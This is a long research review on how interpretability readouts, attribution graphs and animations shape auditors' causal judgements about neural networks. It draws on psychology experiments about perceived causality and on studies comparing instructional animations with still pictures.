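In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a line of code that generates random numbers. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although the calculation didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. With the inputs renamed "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30, so the names were a cause of the mistake.

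Thousands of such experiments provide statements that a reader can mark as true or false, such as "renaming the inputs would change the answer". Karvonen and colleagues counted a statement as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. The false statements were plausible because each described an edit that the program had selected to test.

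An AI predictor read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each statement was true. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools that put a model's internal states into words. One answers questions about a state, another writes a free-form description of it, and the third lists its active features with a short label for each. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was similar for two models under study and for predictors from three companies.

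The tools changed some of the predictor's answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they misled it or left out what mattered. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the request that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the free descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to guess causes from clues such as a concept appearing near the words where the behaviour occurred.

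All three tools produce readouts. The researchers excluded interventions because a predictor that could change the request or the internal states could come close to running the experiment itself. The results are therefore not evidence against activation patching. They concern which edits to a request change a response, not the mechanism inside the network, and they don't show how people would do with the same readouts. The statements would suit a test of people because they include both true and false claims about causes, and because an experimenter could present each readout in more than one format.

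### How people turn an attribution graph into a picture

Published attribution graphs reflect many decisions by the people who prepared them, although they look like the output of a program. After software has pruned the graph, a researcher usually opens the remaining features one by one and reads the texts that activate each most strongly. The researcher then groups features that seem to mean the same thing, names each group, and leaves out what looks irrelevant. Many researchers work backwards from the model's answer. They may then suppress or amplify a group to see whether the answer changes.

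*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that grouping and naming the features of one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes researchers using visualizations from the first hypothesis to the final check. It warns that people can generalize too far from visualizations and recommends supporting claims with further experiments.

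Patel and colleagues had a language model describe each feature and sort the descriptions into named groups. They compared its groups with groups people had made for 15 graphs. In one test, another language model received a group's description and ten features, and had to pick the feature that belonged to the group. In a second test, it received ten texts and had to pick the five that activated features in the group.

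| Who made the groups | Features included | Groups | Correct feature picked | Correct texts picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Language model, 50 most influential features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Language model, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first two columns show how much a finished picture depends on who or what made it. People and the language model produced similar numbers of boxes, but the boxes contained about six times as many features when the language model sorted the whole graph. A viewer who sees only the named boxes can't tell these cases apart.

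The last two columns measure whether each group makes sense by itself, not whether the groupings agree, since a person and a program could divide the same graph into different but equally sensible groups. The feature test also favours the automated method, which forms groups from written descriptions much like the ones in the test. People can consider a feature's layer, its position in the text, and the arrows that connect it to others, none of which the automated method uses. On arithmetic problems, the automated method's labels were too coarse to capture how the model was known to calculate.

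The automated method did better on questions with an obvious intermediate step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model can first identify Texas. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 such questions, and in two of the other three, the researchers found relevant features it had missed. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made the correct answer more likely. These results are better evidence for the labels than a judgement that the labels sound coherent.

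Birardi and Paulo tried to make a model answer "Austin" to questions about 49 other states. Sets of features chosen by their automated labels and sets chosen by their handmade labels each worked for about 80% of the states, while sets chosen only for their influence in the graph worked for six and random sets worked for none. The labels were therefore informative about what the features do.

The researchers made choices in this test too. For each pair of states, they tried seven combinations of groups and, where these failed, a range of strengths, and they counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. They gave the random features a similar search, so the search doesn't explain the difference. Even with this search, the success rate across four subjects ranged from 78% for book authors to 19% for painters' first names. Diagrams with equally clear labels could therefore differ greatly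 in reliability from one subject to another.

People also choose which graphs to publish. Patel and colleagues used their method to label graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, had a language model select ten that looked interesting, and found two worth presenting. In one, the model completed a sentence about a highway beside "the North" with "Fork". The graph contained many river features, although the sentence didn't mention water, and the model went on to name a river. Patel and colleagues suggest that it had planned ahead. Anyone who saw only these two graphs would overestimate how often the method produces such striking results.

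### Data scientists and charts of feature importance

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), an influential study that predates these tools, Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted problems in a dataset about income and watched 11 practitioners at a large technology company examine a model trained on it. Six participants used charts from a generalized additive model, which adds up the separate effects of features such as age and education. The other five used SHAP charts for a different type of model.

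The researchers planted or asked about six common problems. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the higher earners with 38, the average age in the data, so the chart of age against income had a spike at 38. Four of the 11 participants questioned it. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

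Some of the charts used in the sessions had different scales, so bars of the same length could represent different amounts. One participant complained about this, but many others overlooked it and misjudged how much each feature had contributed to a prediction. Kaur and colleagues didn't test charts with matching scales, so it's unclear how many of these errors the format caused.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests that they paid some attention to the content. But they were just as confident in the explanations and just as willing to deploy the model. Across all conditions, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

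When the researchers asked participants what the score on the chart for a single prediction represented, only 5.6% described it accurately, and more than half misunderstood it completely. Participants who read the charts more accurately were also more confident that they understood them. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

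Users of the additive model's charts answered more questions correctly and reported less mental effort than SHAP users. The two groups saw different models and different quantities, so these results don't show that the charts' format is better.

Some participants trusted a tool because it was popular and publicly available, and changing the chart would not address that. Similarly, in the workshop that preceded PatchLens, several of the philosophy students told Lincroft and colleagues that they trusted the logit lens because of conversations with the organizers rather than its output.

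### Auditors with AI assistants

Auditors increasingly receive a suggested verdict along with the evidence. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people look for harmful or misleading responses from shopping chatbots, with and without AI assistants. The assistants proposed things to try, marked possible failures, and drafted the report. The auditors could see only what the chatbots wrote, not their internal states.

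With the assistants, the share of attempts that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of approaches. Auditors also often accepted the assistants' judgements and draft reports with little change. They may have trusted the assistants too much, but accepting the drafts would also be reasonable if the drafts were good. The comparison switched all the assistants on or off together, so it can't show what auditors would have done with the same evidence but no suggested verdict.

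Park and colleagues then showed four responsible AI practitioners a dashboard that pooled the results of many audits. Besides a summary of the failures, the practitioners wanted to know which areas the auditors had covered, how they had produced each failure, and whether the same steps would still produce it after a fix. Answering the last question would require the dashboard to keep the individual conversations behind its totals.

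## Laboratory studies of cause and intention seen in moving shapes

None of the studies of model displays measured whether motion alone leads people to see a cause that isn't there. Psychologists have investigated this since the 1940s, mostly with a few plain shapes on a blank background. One drawn shape can't push another, so when viewers report a push, that impression must come from the timing and layout of the display or from their own assumptions.

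### Michotte's launching display

The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte published the best-known of these experiments in 1946. His display starts with a black square on the left and a red square some distance to its right. The black square moves towards the red one at a steady speed. When they touch, the black square stops, and the red one immediately moves off in the same direction at the same speed. Viewers usually say that the black square bumped into the red one and made it go. This impression is known as the launching effect. If the black square keeps moving after contact and the two travel together, viewers say that it pushes or carries the red one, which Michotte called entraining.

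Michotte painted lines on paper discs and rotated them behind a slit, so that viewers saw small shapes gliding along a track. A computer shows a series of still images instead. *Michotte’s research on perceptual impressions of causality* (White, 2025) describes a replication that used a black square and a red square, each 12.4 mm wide. The squares move at 124 mm per second on a screen that shows 60 images per second, so the black square jumps about 2 mm from one image to the next. One image shows the squares exactly side by side. In the next, the black square is in the same place and the red one is 2 mm further on.

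Viewers see the cause running one way, from the square that arrives to the square that leaves. In a real collision, the objects exert equal forces on each other, so it would be just as true that the red square stops the black one, but viewers don't report this.

### Which of Michotte's claims held up

Michotte's book describes 95 experiments without any statistical analysis. In many of them, the only observers were Michotte or Michotte and two colleagues. White ran 14 experiments, most of them based on Michotte's, with 100 psychology students in two groups of 50. The results supported six of White's 18 preregistered predictions, partly supported six and did not support six.

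After most clips, students rated how far they agreed with statements such as "The black square made the red square move by bumping into it." Average ratings ranged from almost 0 to nearly 10. The standard launching clip scored 8.62 on this statement and 1.60 on a statement that the red square moved independently, which confirms the basic effect. Varying the size of either square between 2.5 and 93 mm did not significantly affect the launching ratings. With bars only 0.62 mm wide, however, students mostly saw one bar pass across the other, as Michotte had reported for very narrow shapes.

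Movement elsewhere in the display made a large difference, even when the black square still touched the red one and the red one moved off at once.

| What happened in the clip | Black square made the red one move | Red square moved independently |
|---|---|---|
| Standard launch | 8.62 | 1.60 |
| Five red squares set off one after another, and the black square touched the last to leave | 2.88 | 7.26 |
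| The red square moved back and forth before contact | 3.84 | 6.30 |
| A blue square crossed from the other side | 4.20 | 6.02 |
| The black square went back to its starting point after contact | 7.90 | 2.78 |
| The two squares first moved towards each other | 8.14 | 2.44 |

Michotte had reported the same results, except that he said the effect was destroyed when the black square went back. He had also reported that in some of these clips the effect returned if viewers fixed their eyes on the point of contact. White found that telling people where to look made no significant difference, although without an eye tracker it's impossible to be sure they looked there.

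The evidence against another of Michotte's claims was clearer. He described clips in which the red square was already moving when the black one caught up with it, and said viewers saw a launch even if the red square kept the same speed or slowed down after contact. In White's experiment, launching ratings averaged 6.72 when the red square sped up, but about 2 when it didn't.

The replication also showed that a change of speed can reverse which square seems to move the other. In one clip, the squares moved off together three times as fast as the black square had arrived. Students who had to choose a description of this clip preferred the one in which the red square pulled the black one.

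### Delay, gap and angle

A delay before the red square moves weakens the impression of a push. White tested 13 delays of up to 200 milliseconds. Students rated the two statements about launching and independent motion and a third, that the black square made the red one move after the two had briefly stuck together.

| Delay after contact | Launching | Launching after sticking | Independent motion |
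|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 8.54 | 1.84 | 1.10 |
| 50 ms | 7.52 | 4.00 | 1.70 |
| 100 ms | 5.16 | 7.20 | 1.90 |
| 200 ms | 4.70 | 8.10 | 2.70 |

Michotte reported that the launching effect disappeared when the delay reached about 150 ms, and that viewers then saw two independent movements. White's students still favoured a causal description at 200 ms. They may have seen a delayed push, or they may have reasoned that the black square must have had something to do with the movement.

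A second group watched a single square that paused halfway across the screen. A pause of 17 ms, or one frame, lowered their ratings of continuous motion from 9.54 to 4.20. With the same delay between two squares, launching ratings were still 8.90. Viewers can therefore notice a break in movement and still see a push, which contradicts Michotte's suggestion that the two impressions change together.

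A gap between the squares had a stronger effect than a delay. The average launching rating was 6.32 with a gap of 3.1 mm, 4.03 with a gap as wide as one square, and 2.68 with a gap of 90 mm. Faster movement raised the ratings slightly. In another experiment, the first disc travelled above the second disc's path and stopped at different points along the way. At most 16 of 50 students chose the description in which the first disc made the second one move.

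The direction in which the second object leaves also affects judgements of cause. Woods, Lehet and Chatterjee (2012), in *Context Modulates the Contribution of Time and Space in Causal Inference*, varied delay and angle together in clips of a blue ball hitting a red one. Sixteen people judged whether the blue ball had caused the red one to move. Each figure below is the percentage of "yes" answers out of 32.

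| Delay after contact | Straight ahead | 30° off course | 60° off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 94% | 81% | 63% |
| 100 ms | 78% | 41% | 28% |
| 200 ms | 50% | 31% | 13% |
| 267 ms | 47% | 19% | 9% |

People accepted either a considerable delay or a considerable change of direction, but seldom both.

### Recent experience and realism

The percentages in that table depend on what else people saw. Only 2% of the clips were clean collisions, with no delay or change of direction. Woods and colleagues repeated the experiment on new groups of 16 people, with clean collisions making up 25% and then 75% of the clips. For a ball that left straight ahead after 200 ms, the share of causal judgements fell from 50% to 41% and then 28%. For a ball that left at once but 60° off course, it fell from 63% to 50% and then 20%. The 75% version was about four times as long as the 2% version, so practice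 may explain some of the change.

A single clip can also affect how people judge the next one. Deodato and Melcher (2022), in *The effect of perceptual history on the interpretation of causality*, estimated the delay at which each of 16 people would call a collision causal half of the time. The delay averaged 79 ms, but was about 14 ms longer just after a person had answered "causal" than just after "non-causal". People were therefore biased towards repeating their last answer, whereas frequent clean collisions made them stricter. The researchers note that the previous answer may have changed how long the delay seemed rather than how causal the collision looked.

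The 50% point was 79 ms for these viewers and around 200 ms for straight collisions in the first experiment by Woods and colleagues. The launching effect has no single cutoff delay that a designer could use as a safe threshold.

Making a display look real doesn't necessarily make it look more causal. In *Phenomenal Causality and Sensory Realism* (Meding, Bruijns and colleagues, 2020), nine people each watched 800 clips of collisions with delays of up to 400 ms and rated, from 1 to 9, how probable it was that a preceding event had caused the second object to move. On average, photorealistic billiard balls that moved much like Michotte's shapes scored about 0.4 points lower than plain discs. When the same balls also rebounded and slid as real ones do, they scored about 1.5 points higher than the discs. Showing the balls in three dimensions had no consistent effect.

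Meding and colleagues discuss a conflict between cues as a possible explanation for the lower score. A ball that looks real but stops instantly on contact may seem wrong in a way that a plain disc doesn't.

### Whether people see causes or infer them

Deodato and Melcher trace the argument over these results to philosophy. David Hume held that people infer causation rather than perceiving it as they perceive colour or shape. Immanuel Kant held that people must already have the concept of a cause to interpret what they see. Michotte believed his displays showed that people perceive causation directly.

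White reviews several findings that support Michotte's account. In one experiment, a flickering pattern shown to one eye temporarily kept people from noticing a faint clip shown to the other. People detected launching clips sooner than similar non-causal ones, even though they only had to report seeing something. Infants of about six months also respond differently to launching and non-causal clips.

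Other evidence comes from adaptation, in which staring at something moving can make a still object seem to drift the other way. After watching many launches, people judged later collisions as causal less often, but only when the collisions fell on the same part of the retina. A change in reasoning should not depend on where the image falls in the eye. However, Meding and colleagues note that researchers have criticized this experiment.

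Knowing that they are watching shapes on a screen doesn't remove people's impression either. Vicovaro, Squadrelli Saraceno and Dalmaso (2024), in *Exploring the influence of self-identification on perceptual judgments*, tested whether identifying with one of the shapes would change it. Participants learned to associate one shape with themselves and another with a stranger. They then watched one shape set the other in motion and rated how much they had caused the stranger's movement, or the stranger had caused theirs. The researchers expected participants to rate themselves as stronger causes, but the ratings depended on how the shapes moved and hardly at all on which shape represented the participant.

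Other evidence raises doubts about whether viewers' reports describe what they see. White describes an experiment in which viewers rated a collision with a 250 ms delay above 60 on a 101-point scale when it was the first clip they saw. After a standard launch, they rated the same clip below the middle of the scale. White doubts that a visual impression would change so much after only three clips, and suspects that some people at first reported what they thought must have happened.

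The wording of the question also matters. In one earlier study, participants judged whether a clip came from a real collision, and they gave low ratings even when the gap was only 2 mm. White asked whether one square "made" the other move, told people that this impression was possible without contact, and got fairly high ratings with a 3.1 mm gap. Participants in the earlier study may have judged only whether the blocks touched.

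White's results also count against a strict version of the perceptual theory, which holds that people are born with a mechanism that responds whenever one object touches another and the second immediately moves. Such a mechanism should have responded to the launch among the five red squares. White considers an alternative theory that people compare what they see with memories of pushing and pulling things, but it is still too vague to test easily.

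Vicovaro and colleagues conclude that spoken or numerical reports of causation mix vision with reasoning, and that it is virtually impossible to separate the two in the reports themselves. The distinction would still matter to a designer, because a caption saying "order does not imply influence" could correct a mistake in how auditors reason about an animation. If the animation misled them through vision, the caption might help them discount the impression but wouldn't remove it.

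Auditors may also be more easily misled than the people in these experiments. People who see one drawn square launch another can reject the impression of force because they know that drawings don't exert any. Auditors can't reject a false impression on such general grounds, because parts of a neural network do affect one another.

### Misreporting the order of events

Causal impressions can also change what people say happened first. Christos Bechlivanidis and David Lagnado tested 229 participants and found that they tended to report a presumed cause as coming before its effect, even when they had seen the opposite order (Dolan, 2013, *Study on the psychology of causality*).

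Later experiments used a simpler display with three objects in a row, A, B and C. In an ordinary chain of collisions, A would hit B, and B would then hit C. In the experimental clip, C starts to move when A touches B, and B starts 150 ms later, so B can't have set C in motion. Yet viewers typically remember the objects moving in the order A, B, C, and report that A moved B and B moved C.

In *Time Reordered*, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado ruled out the possibility that viewers had lost track of one object through inattention and guessed. When viewers compared clips, they also judged one with the order A, B, C to be a better match for what they had seen than the clip they had actually watched.

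This left open whether people saw the wrong order or saw the right one and misremembered it. Bechlivanidis, Buehner and colleagues (2022) tested this in three experiments with 607 people, reported in *Human Vision Reconstructs Time to Satisfy Causal Constraints*. Participants watched the clip repeatedly and matched a brief flash to the moment when B or C began to move. They placed B too early and C too late. Faulty memory of the whole sequence is a poor explanation, because participants were timing one event as it happened.

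The researchers also used a control condition to test whether the errors came from the apparent chain of causes or from the difficulty of timing moving objects. Science and Nonduality's *Strange Illusion Shows The Human Brain Alters Time to Maintain Our Expectations* reports that when one of the objects was out of sight, shifts of the same size did not occur.

These experiments complicate the perceptual theory of launching. Bechlivanidis told PsyPost (*Psychologists uncover a novel perceptual illusion*) that one of the main cues to causation is that the cause comes first. The three-object clip violates that cue and still looks causal, which suggests that causal perception is more flexible than researchers had assumed.

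In *Causality Influences Children’s and Adults’ Experience of Temporal Order*, Tecwyn, Bechlivanidis and colleagues (2020) found the effect in children as well as adults. *Causality shifts the perceived temporal order of audio-visual events* reports a similar bias when people judge whether a sound came before or after two objects met. Their judgements shifted when the objects seemed to bounce off each other and so could have caused the sound.

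### Goals and intentions

Some moving shapes look alive. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle. Viewers described the shapes as aggressive, shy or brave, and told remarkably similar stories about them (Parovel, 2023, *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*).

Parovel's review links such descriptions to movements that make shapes look more alive, such as starting without a visible outside cause, suddenly changing speed or direction, and heading towards a goal. Timing can also make viewers see a social event instead of a collision. If the second square in Michotte's display moves away quickly before the first one reaches it, viewers say that it is running away. Vicovaro and colleagues report that this impression occurs when the first square moves at 4 cm per second and the second leaves between 50 and 400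 ms before contact.

Descriptions like these could be figures of speech, so later researchers measured whether people could detect a chase. They showed people many moving shapes, one of which, the "wolf", chased another, the "sheep". When the wolf's heading strayed by more than 30° from a direct line to the sheep, people could no longer detect the chase, although the wolf was still closing in.

People can also see a chase where there is none. Vicovaro and colleagues describe the "wolfpack effect", in which a group of moving shapes keeps pointing at a target without following it, and viewers have a strong impression that the group is hunting it.

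Parovel argues that people detect signs of life at an early stage of vision. Vicovaro and colleagues agree that visual processes contribute, but cite evidence that judgements about social causes also depend on culture, on whether viewers believe the objects are alive, and on what they have heard about the characters' personalities. Labels could similarly influence auditors, who might see more purpose in a moving dot called "deception" than in one called "feature 4,071".

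### Predictions for an animated network

These experiments used moving objects, not diagrams of computation, and viewers described what they saw without having to predict the result of a knockout. The claims below about network displays are therefore predictions extrapolated from these results.

In the small constructed network, component A activates before B but has no effect on it. An animation showing both as fixed circles that brighten in turn, one per second, would lack most of the cues that make launching displays look causal.

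| Cue | Fixed circles that light up in turn | How a designer could add the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Missing, because the circles stay apart | Send a pulse from one circle until it touches the next |
| Short delay | Missing at one circle per second | Light the next circle as soon as the pulse arrives |
| Shared direction | Mostly missing, though lights in a row may seem to travel | Move pulses in a straight line from layer to layer |
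| Little other movement | Present with two circles, missing in a busy network | Hide or dim everything except one pair |

Someone watching the slow version shouldn't have a strong impression that A sets off B, but might still infer it. White cites a study in which 72 people described a collision with a delay of 1,250 ms. Only 8% described a physical cause, but six of the 12 people who saw this clip first did. An auditor opening an unfamiliar animation is more like those 12 than like people who have just seen a clean collision for comparison.

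Speeding up the animation would shorten the delay but leave the gap between the circles. Viewers might then see a single light pass from A to B, much as White's students saw one narrow bar pass across another. An auditor could wrongly conclude from this, as from a launch, that B would stay dark without A.

A pulse that leaves A and touches B as B lights up should be far more persuasive. B would not need to move, because Vicovaro and colleagues note that people can also see a cause when an object changes colour, size or shape after contact. NeuroViz, which animates a network in training, already uses pulses that travel along connections. The same cues would make a false link equally persuasive, so the designer of the A-and-B animation should send one pulse from the input X to A and another from X directly to B, with none between A and B. Viewers would then have the strongest impression of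 a cause where there is one.

In a large network, many components light up together, layer after layer, at a regular pace. This resembles the display in which five red squares set off one after another, which greatly weakened the launching effect. Viewers might see a general wave of activity without connecting any particular pair of components. Hiding the rest of the network to make one pair easier to follow would strengthen the impression that the pair is connected, whether or not it is. Photorealistic rendering alone probably wouldn't strengthen that impression, since it lowered the ratings of billiard balls that didn't also move realistically.

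The reordering experiments suggest that if a fast animation lights up components about 150 ms apart, in an order that conflicts with what an auditor expects, the auditor may report the expected order instead. The auditor could then miss useful evidence, because a component that becomes active later can't have caused an earlier one's activity. A stepwise display or a still picture with numbered layers would let the auditor check the order.

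Pulses that appear without a visible source, speed up or turn towards an output could make the network seem to pursue a goal. Steady pulses that start at a visible input should reduce that impression. The effect of slowing the pulses down is less certain, because slow motion can make human actions on video look more deliberate.

An experiment could test these predictions with small networks, half of which have a real link from A to B. Some participants would see the circles light up in turn, some would see a pulse travel between them, and others would see a still picture with the same values and order. All would answer whether knocking out A would change B. Their answers for the unlinked pairs would show whether the pulse helped people tell linked pairs from unlinked ones or only made them readier to say "yes".

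## Experiments on learning mechanisms from animations and still pictures

The launching experiments test whether motion makes people see a cause. Educational psychologists have tested whether it also helps people understand a mechanism. In a typical experiment, one group of students watches an animation of a pump or a storm, another studies still pictures of it, and both take the same test on how it works. Unlike ratings of moving squares, their answers can be marked right or wrong.

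### Two principles for useful graphics

In *Animation*, Tversky, Morrison and Bétrancourt (2002) proposed two conditions a graphic has to meet. One is the congruence principle, which says that the structure and content of a display should match the understanding viewers are supposed to form. People think of a route as a series of turns, for example, so a route map should make the turns clear and can simplify the rest. This principle makes animation seem ideal for showing anything that changes over time.

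The apprehension principle is that people must be able to perceive and understand the display accurately. Animations often violate it because they are too fast or too complicated. For centuries, painters drew the legs of galloping horses incorrectly because the legs moved too quickly to follow.

The congruence principle doesn't always favour animation either. People often think of smooth events as a series of separate steps, which is why assembly instructions usually have one picture per step. A language model computes in steps, and there is no movement between one layer and the next for an animation to show. By this reasoning, numbered pictures should suit the computation at least as well as an animation.

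### Animations that contained more information

Tversky and colleagues also argued that most of animation's apparent successes had other causes. One of their examples is a lesson by Baek and Layne (1988) on how speed and time determine distance. Students who saw an animation of two dashed lines moving at different speeds did better than students who saw a static display, which was essentially a table of distances, times and average speeds. The experiment can't show whether the motion helped or whether lines are easier to understand than a table. A fairer comparison would have used still lines with lengths proportional to the distances.

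Other animations included facts that the still pictures left out. In a lesson on Newton's laws, the animation showed each kick that started or stopped a ball, while students with the still picture had to learn this from the text. Some experiments let students control the animation or asked them to predict what would happen next. Both activities help people learn even without animation, so these experiments could not isolate the effect of motion.

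Thompson and Riding (1990) came closer to a fair test. They taught Pythagoras' theorem with a paper diagram, an animation that jumped from step to step, or a continuous animation. The paper diagram and the stepped animation contained equivalent information, but the continuous animation also showed the small movements between steps. Students who saw the continuous version did best. Animation may convey those small movements well, but Tversky and colleagues thought it was unknown whether stills that included them would do as well.

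### Average results

Three meta-analyses found a small average advantage for animation over still pictures: *Instructional animation versus static pictures* (Höffler and Leutner, 2007), *Does animation enhance learning?* (Berney and Bétrancourt, 2016), and *Gender Imbalance in Instructional Dynamic Versus Static Visualizations* (Castro-Alonso, Wong and colleagues, 2019).

Their effect sizes, d and g, express the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. g is nearly the same as d but corrects for a bias in small samples. The last column of the table assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. That column would show 50% if animation made no difference.

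| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Average advantage of animation | 95% confidence interval | Share of the still-picture group that an average animation student would outscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Höffler and Leutner | 76 | d = 0.37 | 0.25 to 0.49 | 64% |
| Berney and Bétrancourt | 140 | g = 0.226 | 0.12 to 0.33 | 59% |
| Castro-Alonso and colleagues | 82 | g = 0.23 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 59% |

Of the 140 comparisons that Berney and Bétrancourt analysed, 83 showed no significant difference between animations and still pictures, 43 significantly favoured animations, and 14 significantly favoured still pictures.

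The three meta-analyses share some experiments, so the agreement between their averages is weaker evidence than it looks. They also include experiments that Tversky and colleagues criticized. Baek and Layne's experiment with moving dashes contributes an effect of 0.357 to Berney and Bétrancourt's average, and the lessons on Newton's laws contribute five effects to the 2019 average, four of which favour animation. Animation's advantage might be smaller if all the stills had contained the same facts as the animations.

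### When animation had an advantage

Berney and Bétrancourt compared groups of experiments to find out when animation helped. They counted content as "pictorial" if it looked like the thing it represented, even in a simple sketch. "Abstract" content included symbols, charts, diagrams and maps.

| Feature of the display | Comparisons | Average advantage of animation (g) | 95% confidence interval |
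|---|---|---|---|
| No control over the pace | 96 | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.44 |
| Play button only | 17 | 0.13 | −0.13 to 0.39 |
| Play and stop buttons | 15 | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.31 |
| Full control, including rewinding | 12 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.17 |
| Pictorial content | 91 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.38 |
| Abstract content | 26 | 0.01 | −0.18 to 0.19 |

The pacing result surprised the researchers, since control should make a fast animation easier to follow. But it doesn't show that giving viewers control makes an animation worse, because the rows come from different experiments, with different topics and tests, and only 12 comparisons involved full control. One possible explanation is that people who can stop an animation anywhere in effect use it as a set of still pictures, which makes the two formats more alike.

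The result for abstract content matters more for auditors because logit lens grids and attribution graphs are both abstract in this sense. Animating such content made almost no difference on average, though the interval includes modest effects in either direction.

Höffler and Leutner found much larger advantages for highly realistic animations, such as videos (d = 0.76), and for learning physical procedures (d = 1.06). Auditors don't need to learn physical procedures, so these results have little bearing on network displays.

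Castro-Alonso and colleagues were mainly interested in gender. The average advantage was 0.07 in samples that were at least 60% female and 0.36 in samples with fewer women. This is also a comparison between different experiments, and the only experiment in their collection that tested the effect of gender directly found the opposite pattern.

### Learning exactly how something moves

Animation should help most when students have to learn the details of a movement. *When learning from animations is more successful than learning from static pictures* (Ploetzner, Berney and Bétrancourt, 2021) describes a reanalysis of the 2016 data that supports this. Animation's average advantage was 0.04 when students didn't need to learn how anything changed. It was 0.34 when they had to learn simple features of a change, such as the direction of a movement, and 0.65 for complex ones, such as whether something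 sped up or slowed down.

They then ran an experiment with 88 university students, using a mechanism that turns steady rotation into irregular motion. One part swings back and forth unevenly, and another stops three times per cycle, for a different length each time. Even engineers can find such movements hard to work out from a diagram. Students studied one still picture, four numbered stills or an animation for two minutes. They then picked the movement they thought was correct for each of the five moving parts from four short animations. In a separate test, after another viewing, they picked the arrangement they thought was correct for each pair of connected parts from four pictures.

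| Display | Movements identified | Arrangements identified |
|---|---|---|
| One still picture | 35% | 98% |
| Four still pictures | 33% | 73% |
| Animation | 76% | 73% |

Guessing would give 25% on either test. The animation more than doubled the score for movements, with an effect size above 2.3 compared with either kind of still display. The single picture gave better scores for arrangements than the four stills or the animation, so a display that adds stages can make the layout harder to learn.

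The effects are large, but the animation group had to recognize movements they had watched, while the others had to infer them. The stills lacked the timing information needed to answer the test questions. The experiment therefore supports using animation to convey irregular movement, but it does not show that animation is better than a still display of the same information. A line graph of each part's position over time could have shown the pauses and changes of speed.

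Ploetzner and colleagues also point out that they tested perceptual learning, not conceptual understanding. A student could recognize how the output gear moves without knowing which part makes it stop. Similarly, an auditor could remember that a component became active late without knowing whether it affected the answer.

### A cistern on paper and on a screen

Mayer, Hegarty and colleagues (2005) compared illustrated text on paper with narrated animations on a computer in four experiments, each on a different topic. Castro-Alonso and colleagues calculated effects that favoured paper in all four: −0.31 for lightning, −0.50 for a toilet cistern, −0.57 for ocean waves and −0.64 for car brakes.

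The cistern is a good test of understanding a mechanism because its parts act on one another in a chain. Students had to learn how pressing the handle leads to a flush and how the tank refills. Those who watched the animation could start it but not control its pace. Berney and Bétrancourt report that they scored 0.36 standard deviations lower than the paper group on remembering the material and 0.90 lower on understanding it. The difference in understanding means that an average student in the paper group would outscore about 82% of the animation group.

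One possible reason is that still pictures make readers work out the movement themselves. However, the paper group also read text instead of hearing speech, and could reread any part at their own speed. These differences could explain the result even if motion had no effect.

Later comparisons suggest that the difference in medium mattered. Paik and Schraw (2013) also taught students how a cistern flushes, but used a computer for both formats and found almost no difference (an effect of −0.06). In the 2019 meta-analysis, animation had an average advantage of 0.26 when both groups used the same medium, while stills had an advantage of 0.20 in the seven comparisons with different media. Some of the evidence for paper diagrams may therefore reflect the medium more than the lack of motion.

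Most people can look at a still picture of the cistern and imagine a lever lifting or a float rising, so an animation adds little. They would find it much harder to imagine how the gear in the irregular mechanism turns, pauses and turns again at a different speed.

### Predicting before watching

If still pictures help because people have to work out the movement, asking students to predict it should help too. Hegarty, Kriz and Cate (2003) tested this by having some students use still diagrams of a flushing cistern to predict how its parts would move before receiving an explanation. Predicting improved their understanding, but the experiments provided no good evidence that animated diagrams were better than still ones.

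Berney and Bétrancourt list effects from these experiments ranging from 1.19 in favour of animation to 0.35 against it. The animated and still displays also differed in whether the commentary was spoken or written, so the effects don't isolate motion. Hegarty reported from her own research that students' understanding of mechanical systems was quite limited with both static and animated diagrams, and that they often developed misconceptions.

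An animation can hide gaps in people's understanding, because every movement looks clear while it is on the screen. Berney and Bétrancourt discuss research on this "illusion of understanding", in which easy viewing leads people to think less about how the parts are related. An auditor could guard against it by writing down what a knockout should do before looking at the result, since making a prediction can reveal what they don't understand.

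### Transience, pauses and cues

Each stage of an animation disappears as the next one arrives, so to compare two stages, viewers have to remember the first while watching the second. They may also miss a change when several things move at once. Replaying the animation lets them look again, but they still can't see the two stages side by side, as they could in a row of stills.

One remedy is to divide an animation into segments and pause between them. Mayer and Chandler (2001) did this with a lesson about lightning and let learners start each segment themselves, which helped them learn. The experiment did not separate the effect of pausing from the effect of learner control, which would require a version that paused and resumed automatically.

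Experiments on viewer control have had mixed results. Boucheix and Guignard (2005) tested control and visual cues with children in *What animated illustrations conditions can improve technical document comprehension in young students*, and Berney and Bétrancourt count it among the studies in which control helped. They also list several studies, including the cistern experiments, in which control did not improve understanding. People who don't yet understand a mechanism may not know which moment to replay.

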